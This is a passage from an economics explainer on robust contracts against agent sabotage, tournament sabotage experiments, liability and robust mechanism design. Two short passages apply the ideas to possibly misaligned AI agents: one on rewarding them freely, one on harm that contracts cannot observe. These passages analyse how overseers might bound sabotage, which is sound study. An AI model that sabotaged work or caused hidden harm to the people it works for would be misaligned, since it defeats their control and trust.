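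|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 21 | 45.5% | 9.55 | 55 | 45 | 15 |
| 44 | 41.7% | 18.33 | 60 | 40 | 5 |
| 56.25 | 40% | 22.50 | 62.50 | 37.50 | 0 |
| 69 | 38.5% | 26.54 | 65 | 35 | −5 |

The share falls as *L* rises, but expected pay rises because the share applies to a larger base. With a damage bound of 44, the consultant gets 41.7% of 144 on average, or 60, compared with half of 100, or 50, when he can do no damage.

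Under these contracts, the client's worst case need not involve any damage. With *L* at 44, a free method that always produced slightly more than 40 would earn the consultant slightly more than his rent of 35 from working. He would switch to it, and the client would keep about 5. The possibility of sabotage hurts her mainly because she must pay to make it unattractive.

### How much possible damage is too much

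A client who does not hire the consultant gets zero. Inducing him to work is worse than that when the guarantee is negative. The guarantee is exactly zero when

*m* + *c* = 2√(*c*(*m* + *L*)).

Squaring both sides and subtracting 4*cm* gives (*m* − *c*)² = 4*cL*, so the threshold is

*L* = (*m* − *c*)²/(4*c*).

For the consultant, this is 75²/100, or 56.25. A cautious client would not hire him if he could cause a loss of 60, even though his work would create a surplus of 75.

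The threshold depends heavily on the cost of effort. The client could tolerate possible damage of up to about 2,450 if the same work cost him 1, but only about 1.11 if it cost him 81. When effort costs more, she has to offer him a larger share to make him work, and she pays that share of the shifted part of output, *L*, as well.

The threat of sabotage also favors less ambitious work. Suppose the consultant could instead write a short memo, which costs him 4 and produces 49 on average, a surplus of only 45. Without sabotage, the memo and the full job both guarantee the client 25. If he can cause a loss of up to 44, the memo guarantees her about 14.43 and the full job only 5. She could hire him for the memo as long as he could not cause a loss of more than about 127.

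The client needs to know *L* to write the contract. If she plans for 21 and the consultant can cause a loss of 44, her guarantee is about −1.13 instead of the 15 she expected. Her contract pays nothing at or below −21, so he has no reason to avoid losses larger than that. Each further unit of possible damage lowers the guarantee by about 0.70, and if he could cause a loss of 210, it would be about −118. Overestimating *L* also lowers the guarantee, but by a limited amount. A client who plans for 44 when the truth is 21 is guaranteed 5 instead of 15.

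The client can tolerate more damage if she chooses the share at random. The lottery that Kambhampati and colleagues found also works with shifted output, under the same conditions on when the draw happens. When *L* is 21, it guarantees her about 31.10, compared with 15 from the best single contract. When *L* is 56.25, no single contract for work guarantees her a profit, but the best lottery guarantees about 20.41. Her guarantee does not reach zero until *L* is about 136.

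### An agent who gains from the damage

If the guarantee from inducing work is negative, the client might consider keeping the consultant on without pay. This works in Carroll's model as long as idling takes no effort and he gains nothing from any other action. He is then indifferent among all actions that take no effort, and the model assumes that he breaks ties in her favor, so he idles. The client gets zero, the same as if she had not hired him. Even if he broke ties against her, giving him a tiny share of shifted output would make him strictly prefer idling to doing damage.

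But the client also has to be sure that the consultant can remain idle without causing damage. Carroll points out that if the principal knows of no costless action, zero pay guarantees her only the lowest possible output, which was zero before and is now −*L*. A consultant halfway through replacing the client's accounting system might cause serious losses just by stopping work.

Zero pay also fails if the consultant can gain from doing harm. Suppose a rival would pay him 36 for the finished work. He would spend 25 on effort and gain 11, and the rival would use the work against the client, who would lose 21. A consultant who received nothing or only a tiny share from the client would sell the work to the rival. If the client cannot exclude him, zero pay guarantees her only −21.

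Let *B*, the private benefit, be the most the consultant can gain from any action apart from his pay, after subtracting the cost of his effort. An action with a private benefit is one with a negative cost. Carroll shows that a model with such actions is equivalent to his original one, once every cost has been raised by the same amount so that the lowest is zero. The cost of working becomes *c* + *B*, and the guarantee is

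*m* + *c* + *B* − 2√((*c* + *B*)(*m* + *L*)).

The client's guarantee is smaller because she can infer less about the consultant's pay from his choice. Whatever he chooses must give him at least his rent from working, but up to *B* of that may come from somebody else. She can therefore be sure only that his expected pay from her is at least his rent minus *B*, and under a linear contract that lower minimum reduces her guarantee.

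With a damage bound of 21, the best contracts are as follows.

| Private benefit *B* | Best share | Expected pay if he works | Client's profit if he works | Client's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.5% | 55 | 45 | 15 |
| 11 | 54.5% | 66 | 34 | 4 |
| 24 | 63.6% | 77 | 23 | −5 |

The share rises with *B* because the client is competing with the consultant's other possible gains. When *B* is 11, the contract gives him a rent of 41 from honest work, so he would not sell the work to a rival for a net gain of 11. The client should worry more about an unknown method that benefits him by 11 and still produces slightly more than 34 on average. Under the contract, he would earn slightly more than 30 from that output on top of the private benefit, and she would keep about 4.

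If she can turn the consultant away, she should do so, because zero is better than −5. But if he already has her passwords and she cannot stop him from using them, she should offer the contract in the last row, because paying him for work guarantees her −5, compared with −21 if she pays him nothing. A manager who cannot dismiss an employee with dangerous access may be in the same position.

Carroll warns that his model does not suit agents who could gain a great deal from undesirable actions, such as stealing all the output. Suppose the consultant can do no damage but can finish the work and keep all of it. He then gains 100 on average at a cost of 25, so *B* is 75. Under any share below 100%, he nets less than 75 from honest work, so he steals. The client can stop him only by giving him everything, which leaves her nothing. The formula gives the same result, since *c* + *B* now equals *m*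 and the guarantee is zero.

If he could sell stolen work for only 36, *B* would be 11 again. If he also could do no damage, a 60% share would guarantee the client 16.

Damage and private benefits are worse for the client together than separately. She can guarantee herself a profit as long as *B* is below 75 when damage is impossible, but *B* has to be below about 16 when the damage bound is 21.

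### An agent who could pay for the damage

These difficulties come from limited liability. Without it, the client could still sell the consultant the whole output for 75, as in the basic model. He would then bear every loss, so she would get 75 however large *L* is. She would also get 75 if he could steal the output, because he would already own it.

For this to work, the consultant must be able to lose the price plus any damage, or 75 + *L*. Carroll allows the minimum payment to be negative, so the same approach covers a consultant who can bear only part of the loss. Suppose *L* is 21 and he can lose up to 30. The client can offer the same 45.5% share and charge him a fixed fee of 30. This removes all of his rent from working and raises her guarantee from 15 to 45. If he can lose 75, she can charge 75, but she must raise his share to about 83% so that he will still sign, which makes her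 guarantee 69.75. If he can lose 96, he can buy the whole output, and she is guaranteed 75.

The client could also make the consultant share losses without charging a fee. Suppose he gets half of any gain and pays half of any loss. Working is worth 25 to him, as it was when no damage was possible. If he has no private benefits, any action he prefers must earn him at least 25, so its expected output must be at least 50. The client is therefore guaranteed 25 for every *L*. Limited liability rules out this contract, because the consultant may be unable or unwilling to pay his half of a large loss.

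*Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (Chassang 2011) starts from a contract of this kind for an investment manager. The manager might get 20% of any returns above what the client would have earned in safe bonds, and pay her 20% of any shortfall. Chassang prefers this to selling the manager the investment outright, because the manager may know much more about its prospects than the client does. Any positive price would be too high in some circumstances, and the manager would then refuse to buy. Carroll's client avoids this problem only because she is certain that the consultant can produce a surplus of 75.

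A full sale can also be unsuitable when production depends on the seller's own effort. Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, study a principal who must supply an input before the agent can produce anything. They drop limited liability and find that a share of output combined with a fixed fee gives the best guarantee. Suppose the consultant needs help from the client's staff, which costs the client 10. If she sold him the whole output, she would have no reason to provide the help. The best contract gives him the largest share that still makes helping worthwhile for her. He gets about 86% of output and pays a fee of about 61, which is also what she is guaranteed after paying for the help.

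Chassang addresses limited liability by having the client work with the manager over many periods, adjusting both his rewards and how much of her wealth he invests. Over time, this links his earnings to her gains almost as closely as if he shared her losses, but he never has to pay her. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) summarizes a version in which the principal sometimes uses a free outside option instead of hiring the agent, so that total payments match those of a linear contract.

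Repetition helps more against a manager who loses a little each month than against a consultant who can ruin the client in an afternoon. Chassang assumes that the results of any two investment choices can differ only by a limited amount in one period, and his contract needs many periods so that small losses can reduce later rewards. If the first act of sabotage ends the relationship, there are no later rewards to reduce.

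Limited liability would matter much less if rewards cost the principal nothing. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) includes an example with AI agents in which rewards are free and unbounded, since raising an AI system's reward need not cost money. Suppose an agent had the consultant's actions and costs, and the principal could offer it a free reward of 100 for each unit of output. Working would be worth 10,000 − 25 = 9,975 to the agent. It would therefore reject any action with an average output below 99.75 if it had no private benefits, or below about 99.51 if *B* were 24. Neither figure depends on *L*, because the principal can make the reward for harmless work as large as she likes without paying for it. The calculation assumes that the agent values the reward and that its private benefits have a known limit, whereas the paper is mainly about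 agents whose preferences are unknown.

### Harm that output does not record

All of these contracts make the consultant care about output, which helps only if the damage reduces output before the client settles his pay. Other harm may come to light years later or affect something she doesn't measure. Suppose he can do the usual work at a cost of 25, or do it carelessly at a cost of 24 by leaving the client's private records unprotected. His report is equally good either way, so the odds of an output of 0, 100 or 200 are the same. The careless work also causes unrecorded harm of up to *H*.

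Any contract based on output pays the agent the same on average for both versions, so he chooses the careless one, which saves him 1. A larger share would raise his pay for both versions by the same amount, and a bonus or a debt contract would also pay him the same on average for both. He doesn't need to wish the client harm, or even to know that he is causing it.

Under any contract, the consultant might have a version of the original worst-case action that costs him the same, has the same odds of each output and causes unrecorded harm of *H*. The guarantee of every contract that induces work therefore falls by *H*. The 50% share is still the best single contract, because the others lose the same amount, and it guarantees the client 25 − *H*.

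| Largest possible harm | Client's guarantee if output records it | Client's guarantee if output does not record it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 21 | 15 | 4 |
| 44 | 5 | −19 |
| 56.25 | 0 | −31.25 |
| 69 | −5 | −44 |

In the middle column, the client reduces her loss by adjusting the contract as the possible harm grows. In the last column, she has nothing to adjust. With a single contract, she should hire the consultant only if *H* is below 25, compared with a limit of 56.25 for recorded damage. The best lottery guarantees about 38.24 before subtracting *H*, which raises the limit for unrecorded harm to about 38.

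The problem remains even if the agent can bear losses. If the consultant buys the output for 75, the client still suffers the unrecorded harm, so the sale guarantees her 75 − *H*. Free rewards do not help either, since a reward of 100 per unit of output is worth the same to a careful agent as to a careless one. If *H* has no limit, no payment for output gives the client any guarantee, and she can protect herself only by restricting what the agent can do or finding a way to observe the harm.

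AISI lists the related open question of how a principal should treat the parts of a possibly misaligned AI agent's behavior that a contract cannot cover. In the worst-case model, the answer depends on what the principal observes. Carroll's theorem about several observed variables covers contracts in which pay depends on the consultant's interviews as well as on output. But if the careful and careless versions involve the same interviews, paying for interviews does not protect the records.

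Auditing the records before payment would make the harm count as ordinary negative output. If the harm could reach 21, a perfect audit would raise the client's guarantee from 4 to 15, so it would be worth up to 11 to her.

An imperfect audit is worth less to the client. If it detects any harm half the time and she doubles whatever it finds, her measure of net output is right on average but can fall as low as −42 instead of −21. Because of limited liability, she has to measure the consultant's share from that lower level, which reduces her guarantee to about 5.84. The calculation also requires that he cannot affect the chance of detection. If he can hide the harm, her measure will be too favorable, and the part the audit misses is again unrecorded harm.

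## Contracts against known kinds of sabotage

Employers often know how a worker could hurt them. A salesperson can withhold leads from a colleague, a manager can gamble with the firm's money, and a contractor can skip a safety check. Economists have designed contracts for several such cases, mostly by working out how the worker's pay gives him a reason to do the harm and then changing that pay.

### Prizes and rivals

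Many firms pay for relative performance, for example by promoting the best of several candidates. A worker can win such a contest by producing more or by making his rivals produce less, so a larger prize encourages both. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) concluded that firms should narrow pay differences somewhat among workers who compete with each other.

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, use a simple model of this trade-off. Three workers compete, and the winner earns Δ more than each loser. A worker's effort *e* adds *e* to his own output and costs him *e*²/70. His sabotage *s* takes *s* from the output of each rival and costs him *s*²/20. Luck adds a random amount between −60 and 60 to each worker's output. In equilibrium, one more unit of effort or of sabotage raises his chance of winning by 1/120, so he increases each until its marginal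 cost is Δ/120. This gives

*e* = 7Δ/24 and *s* = Δ/12.

Each worker has two rivals, so his expected output is *e* − 2*s* = Δ/8. With a spread of 192, his effort adds 56 and his rivals destroy 32.

Suppose a unit of output is worth 1 and the firm must compensate its workers for the cost of everything they do, including sabotage. With a spread of Δ, the surplus per worker is then Δ/8 − Δ²/640, which is largest when the spread is 40. If sabotage were impossible, the best spread would be 120. When sabotage is possible, a spread of 120 loses the firm 7.50 per worker, whereas a spread of 40 earns it 2.50.

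Lazear also allowed for "hawks", who find sabotage easy, and "doves", who find it hard. A pay spread that suits doves would be too wide for hawks.

A worker paid only for his own output would gain nothing by harming a rival. But in a contest the firm only needs to rank the workers, and bad luck that hits all of them equally does not affect the ranking.

### Two experiments

People who sabotage their colleagues try to hide it, so researchers have relied heavily on experiments. Harbring and Irlenbusch recruited 336 students and put them in groups of four, each with one principal and three workers, for 30 rounds. In the main treatments, the principal could set total pay at 300 or 600 and the spread at 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192. The workers then chose effort and sabotage as in the model, although the baseline instructions called them only "A" and "B".

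| Effect of one more unit of spread | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | +0.292 | +0.110 |
| Sabotage | +0.083 | +0.041 |
| Output | +0.125 | +0.030 |

Compared with equal pay, a spread of 192 raised a worker's effort by about 21 and his sabotage by about 8. Each worker had two rivals, so the added sabotage offset nearly four-fifths of the extra effort. The remaining gain in output, about 5, was not statistically significant.

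The principals chose the spreads themselves, so groups with wide spreads may have differed in other ways. The principals seemed to anticipate sabotage, since they offered unequal prizes about 85% of the time when it was impossible but only 59% of the time in the baseline. Sabotage still averaged 5.7 under equal pay in the baseline, although the model predicts zero.

Higher total pay led workers to try harder but not to sabotage less. Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that extra effort both repays a generous principal and improves the worker's chance of winning, while less sabotage only repays the principal. Describing the task as employment and calling the second activity "sabotage" lowered average sabotage from 9.5 to 7.1. Letting the group exchange text messages lowered it to 4.4 and more than doubled output. These groups often settled on high, equal pay. But in the last round, messages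 no longer affected effort or sabotage, so the cooperation probably depended on having more rounds to play.

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, studied a subtler kind of harm. In sessions of eight, 160 students spent 30 minutes preparing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Each student then counted the other students' envelopes and rated their quality between 0 and 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier later assessed the envelopes independently.

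Under the piece rate, students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. The tournament added a $25 bonus for the best worker. In a second version of the tournament, pay and the bonus depended on the average assessment by the supervisor and the seven rivals.

| Treatment | Envelopes per worker | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.65 | 11.12 | 11.74 |
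| Tournament | 14.78 | 12.29 | 11.34 |
| Tournament in which rivals' reports count | 12.30 | 9.63 | 7.60 |

The bonus raised quality-adjusted output by about 1.2 envelopes when only the supervisor's assessment counted. When rivals' reports counted, output fell to about 1.5 envelopes below the piece-rate level. Students systematically undercounted the output of rivals who had produced more than they had, and nine reports credited a rival with no envelopes. Students also rated the quality of rivals' work low in the ordinary tournament, where doing so gained them nothing.

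False reports do not destroy envelopes, so output must have fallen because the students worked less or took less care. Carpenter and colleagues think the students tried less hard because they expected their rivals to cheat them. Only about 60% of those whose pay depended on rivals' reports said they had expected accurate ones, compared with nearly 90% of all participants. When the researchers control for this expectation, the fall in output disappears. However, the students answered the question at the end of the session, so some may have chosen an answer that excused a poor performance.

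Principals in Harbring and Irlenbusch's study could vary the prize spread, so the results bear directly on the size of prizes. Carpenter and colleagues used only one bonus, so their experiment cannot show whether a smaller one would have helped. But they found that the same bonus can raise or lower output depending on who measures performance, which is a reason to keep rivals' reports out of pay decisions.

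Even without sabotage, their bonus was expensive. Eight workers produced about 9.4 more good envelopes and earned about $34 more, so the employer would have gained only if an envelope were worth at least $3.67 to her. (The paper gives $3.57, apparently a slip.)

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study of professional soccer by Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, which found that stronger incentives to win made teams put more effort into both scoring and dirty play, with no net change in goals.

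### Work that nobody measures

A worker can also do harm through neglect. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask why employers sometimes pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives. Their answer is that pay affects how a worker divides his attention, as well as how hard he works.

Suppose the consultant writes a report, which the client can judge, and protects her private records, which she cannot check. Professional habit makes him spend some time on the records anyway. Each extra hour on the report is worth 10 to her, but it takes half an hour away from the records, where an hour is worth 12. The extra hour is therefore worth only 10 − 6 = 4 to her. If she can set his fixed fee freely and he does not mind risk, she should pay him 4 for it. More generally, if an hour of measured work is worth *v*<sub>1</sub>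 and displaces γ hours of unmeasured work worth *v*<sub>2</sub> each, the best rate is

*v*<sub>1</sub> − γ*v*<sub>2</sub>.

Once an hour spent on the records is worth 20, the best rate is zero.

The case for fixed pay is strongest when the unmeasured work is essential and the agent does not care which task he does. A consultant who is willing to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage might divide those hours among tasks as the client asks. But if the client offers even a tiny bonus for the report, he will spend all eight hours on it. The argument requires an agent who will do a fair amount of work without any incentive, unlike the consultant in the earlier examples, who would take the fixed wage and do nothing.

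Weaker incentives help only when rewarding one task leads the agent to neglect another, so they would not stop the earlier consultant who left the records unprotected to save effort. The client could also divide the work, giving the report to one person with strong incentives and the records to someone else on a fixed wage.

Stewart argues in *Adverse Selection and Pay Equality* that firms may offer weak incentives because they cannot tell in advance what type of worker they are hiring. Weak incentives at a particular firm are therefore not proof that it worries about neglect or sabotage.

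### Destroying output or adding to it

Contracts that follow the likelihood-ratio rule can tempt either party to tamper with output. Suppose the consultant's alternative to working is coasting, which costs him nothing and produces 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities of 65%, 30% and 5%. An output of 200 is the best evidence that he worked, and working makes it 20 percentage points more likely. The cheapest way to cover his cost of 25 is therefore a bonus of 125 for an output of 200.

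With this bonus, the client keeps 100 from an output of 100 but only 75 from an output of 200. She would gain 25 by spoiling a full solution, perhaps by withholding data he needs to finish it. If output were the profit of a business, the consultant could cheat too. With a profit of 100, he could secretly borrow another 100, report 200 and collect the bonus. After repaying the loan, he would be 25 ahead.

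In 1990, Robert Innes studied this problem for an entrepreneur who raises money from an investor. He required that the investor's return never fall as profit rises. He showed that, with this requirement and limited liability, the best contract is debt, provided that higher profit is always better evidence of effort. In the example, the client would keep the first 87.50 of output and the consultant would keep the rest. The client would earn about 65.63 on average when the consultant works. The bonus would earn her 68.75 if nobody tampered with output, so preventing tampering costs her about 3.

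The agent may also want to destroy output, as he would under the earlier contract that paid 50 for an output of 100 and nothing for 200. A contract rules out both problems if, for any two outputs with *y′* larger than *y*,

0 ≤ *w(y′)* − *w(y)* ≤ *y′* − *y*.

The first inequality removes the agent's reason to destroy output. The second removes the principal's reason to destroy it and the agent's reason to inflate it with borrowed money.

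Later work relaxed some of Innes's assumptions. In *Moral Hazard and Capital Structure Dynamics*, Dewatripont, Legros and Matthews let the parties renegotiate and found that the best contract is often debt or convertible debt, which the investor can exchange for shares. In *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, Gottlieb and Moreira (2021) considered an agent who has private information about both his costs and the odds of each output. Under some technical conditions on the odds, a single debt contract is still optimal, so the principal does not need a menu of contracts for different types of agent.

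### An agent who can gamble

Debt protects the client from tampering but gives the consultant a reason to gamble. It pays him 12.50 for an output of 100 and 112.50 for an output of 200. If his output is 100, he would accept a fair bet that turns it into 200 or nothing, because the bet raises his expected pay to 56.25. If he always takes the bet, the client's profit from his work falls from 65.63 to 43.75, even though average output is still 100.

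*Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) studies an agent who can take such bets at no cost. On a graph of pay against output, a fair bet lets a risk-neutral agent reach any point on the straight line between two points of the contract. He will gamble wherever this line lies above the contract. This happens on any convex stretch, where pay rises faster as output increases. The principal therefore loses nothing by offering a contract without convex stretches.

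The likelihood-ratio rule has the opposite effect, since it usually favors paying most for the highest outputs. With a risk-neutral agent and limited liability, the two effects together produce a linear contract. In the example, the client should offer a share of about 41.7%, just enough to make working as attractive as coasting. She then earns 58.33, more than she would earn under a debt contract with a consultant who gambles.

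A risk-averse agent already dislikes gambling, so the restriction applies to the value he gets from his pay, and it may matter only at some outputs. Barron and colleagues extend the argument to bets that cost the agent something and to agents who can shift output over time, such as a salesperson who delays a sale.

The earlier contract that gave the consultant half of every gain and none of the losses also encouraged gambling, because it was convex at an output of zero.

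### Harm the agent cannot pay for

Some losses are rare and far larger than the agent's wealth. A party is judgment proof if it cannot fully pay what it owes for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how being judgment proof affects the behavior of a party that could cause an accident.

Suppose that installing a new accounting system carries a 2% chance of a loss of 1,000. A precaution that costs the consultant 10 would reduce the chance to 0.5%. He ought to take it, because it reduces the expected loss by 15. But if he owns only 600, he can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves him only 9 on average and he skips it.

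The consultant above faces strict liability, so he must pay for any loss he causes. Under a negligence rule, he would pay only if he failed to take the precaution. Skipping it would then cost him 2% of 600, or 12, while taking it would cost 10 and free him from liability, so he would take it. He takes the precaution under the negligence rule if he owns at least 500, but strict liability requires him to own about 667.

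Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers two remedies. The law could admit only consultants who own at least 667, but this would also exclude poorer consultants whose work is worth the risk. It could instead require consultants to buy full insurance. An insurer who can see whether the consultant takes the precaution would charge him 5 if he does and 20 if he does not, so he would take it. If the insurer cannot see this, the premium is the same either way, so he skips the precaution. Insurance then makes matters worse when the consultant owns 800, because he would have taken the precaution without it.

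A principal who employs the agent for a long time can also threaten to take away pay she has promised him for the future. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) shows how to use this threat when the agent's effort makes large losses less likely but the principal cannot observe that effort.

Suppose the consultant runs four computer systems for the client. Neglecting precautions would save him 1 a month for each system and raise the monthly chance of a serious failure by two percentage points, however many he runs. A failure must cost him at least 4/0.02 = 200 to keep him careful. If the client has promised him future pay worth 300, she can take away 200 after a failure. He then has only 100 left to lose, which is enough to keep him careful with two systems but not with four. She has to take two systems away from him, even though his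 work on them was profitable.

In the best contract, the principal expands the operation only after a long enough period without losses, and she pays the agent only if his good record continues. She suspends his pay after a loss, suspends investment after further losses, and shrinks the operation if losses keep accumulating. The contract has made the agent careful, so she knows that the accidents were bad luck, but she shrinks the operation anyway because he would have had no reason to be careful without that threat.

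### Which remedies need a list

The negligence rule depends most on a list, because a court has to know which precaution the consultant should have taken. If he causes the same loss in a way nobody foresaw, he may not have broken any standard. Strict liability also covers unforeseen causes, but in the example it works only if the consultant owns more.

Rules about the shape of pay protect against a whole class of actions, so the client does not need to know how someone might destroy output or which fair bets the consultant can find. But they do not protect against actions outside that class. The 25% share, for example, satisfies both inequalities and has no convex stretch, yet it did not stop the consultant from sending the old report.

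To choose a prize spread, a firm needs to know how easily its workers can harm each other. If sabotage in Harbring and Irlenbusch's model cost half as much, each worker's expected output would be −Δ/24, and the best spread would be zero. Equal pay removes the competitive motive for every kind of sabotage, listed or not, but it also removes the incentive to work. A client who sets pay for one task needs to know what the agent might neglect as a result. If she had never thought about her records, she would pay 10 for an hour on the report instead of 4.

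She can use the threat of lost future pay without foreseeing how a system might fail, but she has to know how much the consultant could gain by neglecting it. If a shortcut she did not know about saved him 2 a month per system instead of 1, with the same effect on the risk of failure, a failure would have to cost him 400 rather than 200 to keep him careful.

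## Bergemann and Morris on unknown beliefs

Carroll's client hires one consultant, so the consultant's beliefs about other people don't matter. When several people deal with the same principal, one person's best choice may depend on what he expects the others to do. If the principal doesn't know their beliefs, she cannot be sure how they will respond to her rules, even if she knows everything they can do.

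Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested people who hold private information produce a desired result. In an auction, for example, the seller may want the good to go to the bidder who values it most, but only the bidders know what it is worth to them. The standard theory assumed that the designer knew what the participants believed about each other. In *Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) asked what the designer could still achieve without that knowledge.

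### How a seller can profit from knowing beliefs

Suppose two bidders each value a good at either 1 or 2. Both values are 1 with probability 1/3, both are 2 with probability 1/3, and otherwise they differ. A bidder's own value is therefore a clue to his rival's.

The seller could ask the bidders to report their values, sell to the one with the higher report and toss a coin if they tie. The winner pays 1 if both reported 1, 1.50 if the reports differ, and 2 if both reported 2. Honest reporting is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each bidder whatever the other reports. The seller earns 1.50 on average.

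In *Auction Design with Heterogeneous Priors*, Pham and Yamashita (2023) describe an auction that earns the seller more. It combines a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the losing bid, with a side bet. Each bidder receives 1/3 from the seller if his rival reports 1 and pays her 2/3 if his rival reports 2. A bidder who is the only participant gets the good for free.

A bidder with a value of 1 thinks his rival's value is also 1 with probability 2/3, so on average he neither gains nor loses from the bet. A bidder with a value of 2 puts that probability at 1/3, so he expects to lose 1/3 on the bet, the same amount he expects to gain from the auction. The seller therefore gets the whole surplus of 5/3.

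Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this method in the 1980s. It works because a bidder's beliefs about his rival reveal his own value. Zvika Neeman showed in 2004 that the seller cannot extract the whole surplus without a one-to-one relationship between beliefs and values, according to *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris 2012).

The side bet can also leave the seller with no revenue if the seller is wrong about the bidders' beliefs. In Pham and Yamashita's example, the bidders think that each value may be lower than 1 or 2 by a small amount ε, in a pattern that lets them infer their rival's value from their own. A bidder whose value is exactly 1 is certain that his rival's is almost 2, so he expects to lose the bet and stays out. A bidder whose value is exactly 2 is certain that his rival's is also 2. If both took part, each would lose 2/3, so at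 most one does, and he pays nothing. The seller therefore earns zero, however small ε is.

These beliefs are contrived, but a more ordinary mistake also causes problems. If a bidder with a value of 1 wrongly thinks his rival is equally likely to have either value, he expects to lose 1/6 by competing on these terms.

### Types that include beliefs

In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson criticized game theorists for treating one person's probability assessment of another as common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Bergemann and Morris set out to make such assumptions explicit and then weaken them. They built on John Harsanyi's insight from the 1960s that assuming less common knowledge amounts to allowing more types of participant.

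A participant's payoff type, θ<sub>i</sub>, is his private information about what the outcomes are worth. His belief type consists of his beliefs about the others' payoff types, his beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. Two bidders who both value the good at 1 have the same payoff type but different belief types if one expects a rival with a high valuation and the other expects a rival with a low one.

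A type space lists the full types each participant might have. *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2018) describes each type *t<sub>i</sub>* as having a payoff type and a probability distribution over the other participants' types. The standard model of the two bidders has only two types per bidder, because it attaches a single belief to each value. The universal type space pairs every payoff type with every coherent set of beliefs.

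The choice of type space can affect even basic results. In the usual theory of private-value auctions, first-price and second-price auctions earn the same average revenue under certain conditions. Bergemann and Morris describe work by Hanming Fang and Morris in which each bidder also receives a noisy signal of his rival's value. The two auctions then no longer earn the same average revenue, and either one can earn more.

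Whether honesty pays can depend on beliefs too. Suppose a rule *f* selects an outcome based on the reported payoff types, and *u<sub>i</sub>* is participant *i*'s payoff. The rule is interim incentive compatible on a type space if every type satisfies

E[*u<sub>i</sub>*(*f*(θ), θ)] ≥ E[*u<sub>i</sub>*(*f*(θ′<sub>i</sub>, θ<sub>−i</sub>), θ)] for every false report θ′<sub>i</sub>.

Here θ contains all participants' payoff types, θ<sub>−i</sub> contains those of the others, and the participant takes the average using his own beliefs. "Interim" refers to the stage when he knows his own type but not the others'.

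The rule is ex post incentive compatible if the same inequality holds without the averages, for every combination of payoff types. A participant would then not regret reporting honestly, even after learning what the others knew. Both conditions assume that the others report honestly, whereas a dominant strategy must be best even if they lie. When each person's payoff depends only on his own payoff type, ex post and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility are equivalent.

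### An auction that does not depend on beliefs

Each of two bidders has estimated what an object is worth, and each would revise his estimate if he saw the other's. Bidder *i*'s value is his own signal plus half of his rival's:

*v<sub>i</sub>* = *s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*/2.

If the first bidder's signal is 10 and the second's is 6, the object is worth 10 + 3 = 13 to the first bidder and 6 + 5 = 11 to the second.

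The seller asks both bidders for their signals and gives the object to the one with the higher report. The winner pays what the object would have been worth to him if his signal had equaled his rival's. The first bidder therefore pays 6 + 3 = 9 and gains 4. He would have won at the same price with any report above 6 and lost with any report below it. The second bidder could win only by reporting more than 10, but he would then pay 10 + 5 = 15 for an object worth 11 to him.

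In general, a bidder who wins against an honest rival gains

(*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*/2) − (*s<sub>j</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*/2) = *s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*.

Each bidder wants to win exactly when his signal is the higher one, and an honest report wins in those same cases. This does not depend on probabilities, so neither bidder gains by misreporting, whatever he believes about the other's signal.

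### When a rule works for all beliefs

The designer's rule specifies one or more acceptable outcomes for each combination of payoff types. She can implement the rule on a type space if some mechanism has an equilibrium that always leads to an acceptable outcome. She may use a different mechanism for each type space and may ask people about their beliefs.

Bergemann and Morris prove that in separable environments, the designer can implement a rule on every type space exactly when she can implement it ex post. An environment is separable if the rule allows only one outcome for each combination of payoff types. It is also separable if the rule leaves only payments open, people's payoffs are quasilinear (money adds to or subtracts from them), and the designer can set any payments.

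One direction of the proof is short. If reporting honestly is best for every combination of the others' payoff types, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities a participant assigns to those combinations. Such a mechanism, which asks only for payoff types, therefore works on every type space.

The argument for the other direction applies to a rule that accepts only one outcome for each combination of signals. It uses a type space in which the first bidder might have any signal but is always certain that his rival's signal is 6. If the designer can implement the rule there, no type of the first bidder gains by imitating a type with a different signal. Since all these types are certain that the rival's signal is 6, this is the first bidder's ex post condition when the rival's signal is 6. Repeating the argument for every other signal, and for the second bidder, gives the complete condition.

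Payments complicate the argument because the designer can vary them with beliefs. She might charge a winner 9 if he is certain that his rival's signal is 6, and another amount if he is unsure. But because one bidder's payment does not restrict what she charges the other, she can take each bidder's payments from the type spaces in which he is certain and combine them into one mechanism that ignores beliefs.

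That step may fail if the payments must add up to zero, as when partners divide a business without outside money. The payments that keep each partner honest come from a different type space, so together they may leave a surplus or a deficit. Bergemann and Morris found rules with this constraint that a designer can implement on every type space but not ex post. A rule that accepts several outcomes can cause the same difficulty, because the designer can use people's beliefs to choose among them.

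Beliefs matter less when the designer can set payments freely, because she can offer bets that make people reveal what they believe. In the 2004 version of the paper, Bergemann and Morris used this to reduce the lies she has to prevent to those in which someone reports their beliefs truthfully but misreports their payoff type. The proof deals with these same lies.

### Other equilibria

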